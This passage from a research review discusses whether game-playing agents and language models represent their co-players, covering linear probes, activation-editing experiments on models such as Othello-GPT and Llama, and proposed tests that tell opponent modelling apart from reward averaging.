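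A network can also contain information that a linear probe fails to find, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. For example, a policy network's weights completely determine how it plays, but a linear predictor that used the weights directly did worse than always predicting the average payoff.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether another network could use an embedding to choose a response. In Leduc poker, a responder earned 0.26 on average with informative embeddings and 0.08 with random ones, while a perfect best response would have earned 0.92. The informative embeddings closed about a fifth of the gap between random embeddings and a perfect best response. The estimate is rough because it comes from three runs that varied a lot.

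### Information that play doesn't use

A policy can store information about its partner that has no effect on its actions. Suppose a network plays tit-for-tat but also keeps a tally of its partner's defections. Histories A and B from the previous section differ only in whether the partner retaliated in round 3, so a probe on the tally would distinguish the two partners perfectly. The network would still cooperate after both histories, because its next move depends only on the partner's last move.

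Language models show a similar gap between the information they hold and how they play. Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B while the models played repeated two-by-two games against opponents using fixed mixed strategies. The probes estimated the opponent's action probabilities more accurately than the models did when asked. Best responding to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 per cent of games.

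Sobotka and colleagues also trained a probe on the raw information in the prompt. It predicted the opponent's action probabilities almost as well as the internal probe did. These probabilities are roughly the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, so the model's "belief" about them may be little more than a count. The raw-information probe predicted the opponent's type only about as well as chance, so the models must have processed the information to make the type readable from their internal state.

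Conversely, a model can play well without identifying its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against five kinds of opponent. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, they asked it to identify the opponent and choose an action, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. This measures the answers the model would give at that point, whereas a linear probe searches its hidden layers. The table shows the results at the end of the reasoning. Random guessing would identify 20 per cent of opponents.

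| Opponent | Correctly identified | Probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 83% |
| Always defects | 96% | 94% |
| Random | 26% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 21% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 35% |

The model did well against random opponents because defecting is the best response to them and was also what the model usually did when unsure. Identifying the opponent mattered more against tit-for-tat, where the best response is to cooperate. The model tended to cooperate in rounds where it identified tit-for-tat correctly, but this correlation doesn't show that the identification caused the choice.

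In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested the effect of putting an opponent's belief in the prompt. They used a repeated game of hide-and-seek against simulated opponents whose beliefs they could calculate. When they told GPT-5.4 what its opponent believed, the share of its choices that matched the best response rose from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent, over 54 decisions. The model can therefore use such a belief when given one, but the experiment doesn't show whether it forms the belief unaided, or whether it would act on one stored in its activations.

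### Editing the representation

A more direct test is to edit the activations while leaving the observations unchanged. Suppose a probe computes a single score s = w · h + b, where a high score means "fast partner". Replacing h by

h + ((c − s)/‖w‖²) · w

changes the score to any chosen value c. If the policy uses this information, it should now act as if it had a different partner.

Researchers developed such edits on networks that predict moves in Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how they trained probes to read the board from the activations of one such network, Othello-GPT. They then edited the activations so that the probes read a board with one square changed, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. *MetaOthello* (2026) applied the method to networks trained on several versions of the rules, and found that a probe for one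 version could steer play under another almost as well as that version's own probe. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the same kind of test. All these edits change the board, which is public information in Othello, so the results aren't evidence about co-player models.

An edit needs controls too, because any large change to the activations might alter play. *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares its edits with random changes of the same size. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should leave unrelated information intact, and compares its edits with ones aimed at the wrong target.

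Sobotka and colleagues come closest to editing a co-player model. They added the probe's weights to a language model's activations to shift its estimate of the opponent's mixed strategy towards a target. They then compared the model's choices with those it made when the opponent actually played the target strategy. In the repeated games, the edit brought the two sets of choices closer together in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In a poker game, the edit had almost no effect on gpt-oss.

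The 70 per cent figure is evidence that the estimate has some influence on play. But the comparison was with the model's own play against the target opponent, which was often far from a best response. Llama 3.1, for example, earned only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over random play. An edit could therefore move the model's choices closer to how it plays against the target opponent without moving them closer to the best response.

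In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found a direction in the activations of two language models that separated messages about mutual benefit from messages about putting oneself first. Removing this direction during a repeated prisoner's dilemma made the agents switch actions more often. The game continued after each edited choice, so a changed action could also affect later rounds. However, the direction represents the content of messages, so the result doesn't show that the models represent their co-player.

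None of the 2025 and 2026 studies cited here edits a co-player model and then checks whether play shifts towards the best response to the partner described by the edited model. Tirapongprasert and colleagues leave such edits to future work. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest copying an agent's final memory state into a new episode to see whether the agent adapts faster to the same partner.

Their Overcooked agents could also be used for the missing test. The experimenter could pair an agent with a partner that is fast at task 1, then edit the agent's memory so that the probes classify the partner as fast at task 2. An agent that uses this information should move its partner to task 2, produce less soup for a while, and then correct the mistake as it observes the partner again. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, it may not use the information, or it may hold another copy that the edit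 missed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the direction of the change helps distinguish an agent that infers its partner's type from one that rewards cooperative partners. After history A, the first agent infers that its partner is probably playing tit-for-tat, so it cooperates. If an edit makes the partner look like an unconditional cooperator, this agent should defect. The second agent would become more cooperative.

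An edit can shift even a Q-learner towards the best response. Raising its estimate for T makes the probe output "Column plays L" and makes the agent play T, the best response to L. To distinguish a Q-learner from an opponent modeller, the experimenter can find the direction in a game where Row gains by matching Column, then apply the same edit in a game where Row gains by mismatching.

| Agent | Play after the edit, matching game | Play after the edit, mismatching game |
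|---|---|---|
| Predicts Column's action and best responds | T | B |
| Averages its own rewards | T | T |

Editing the policy's prediction so that it expects Column to play L should lead to opposite actions in the two games, while raising its estimate for T favours T in both. Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game already has both roles, since the seeker gains by matching and the hider by mismatching. They also ran it with Qwen2.5-7B, which is open-weight, so researchers can edit its activations.
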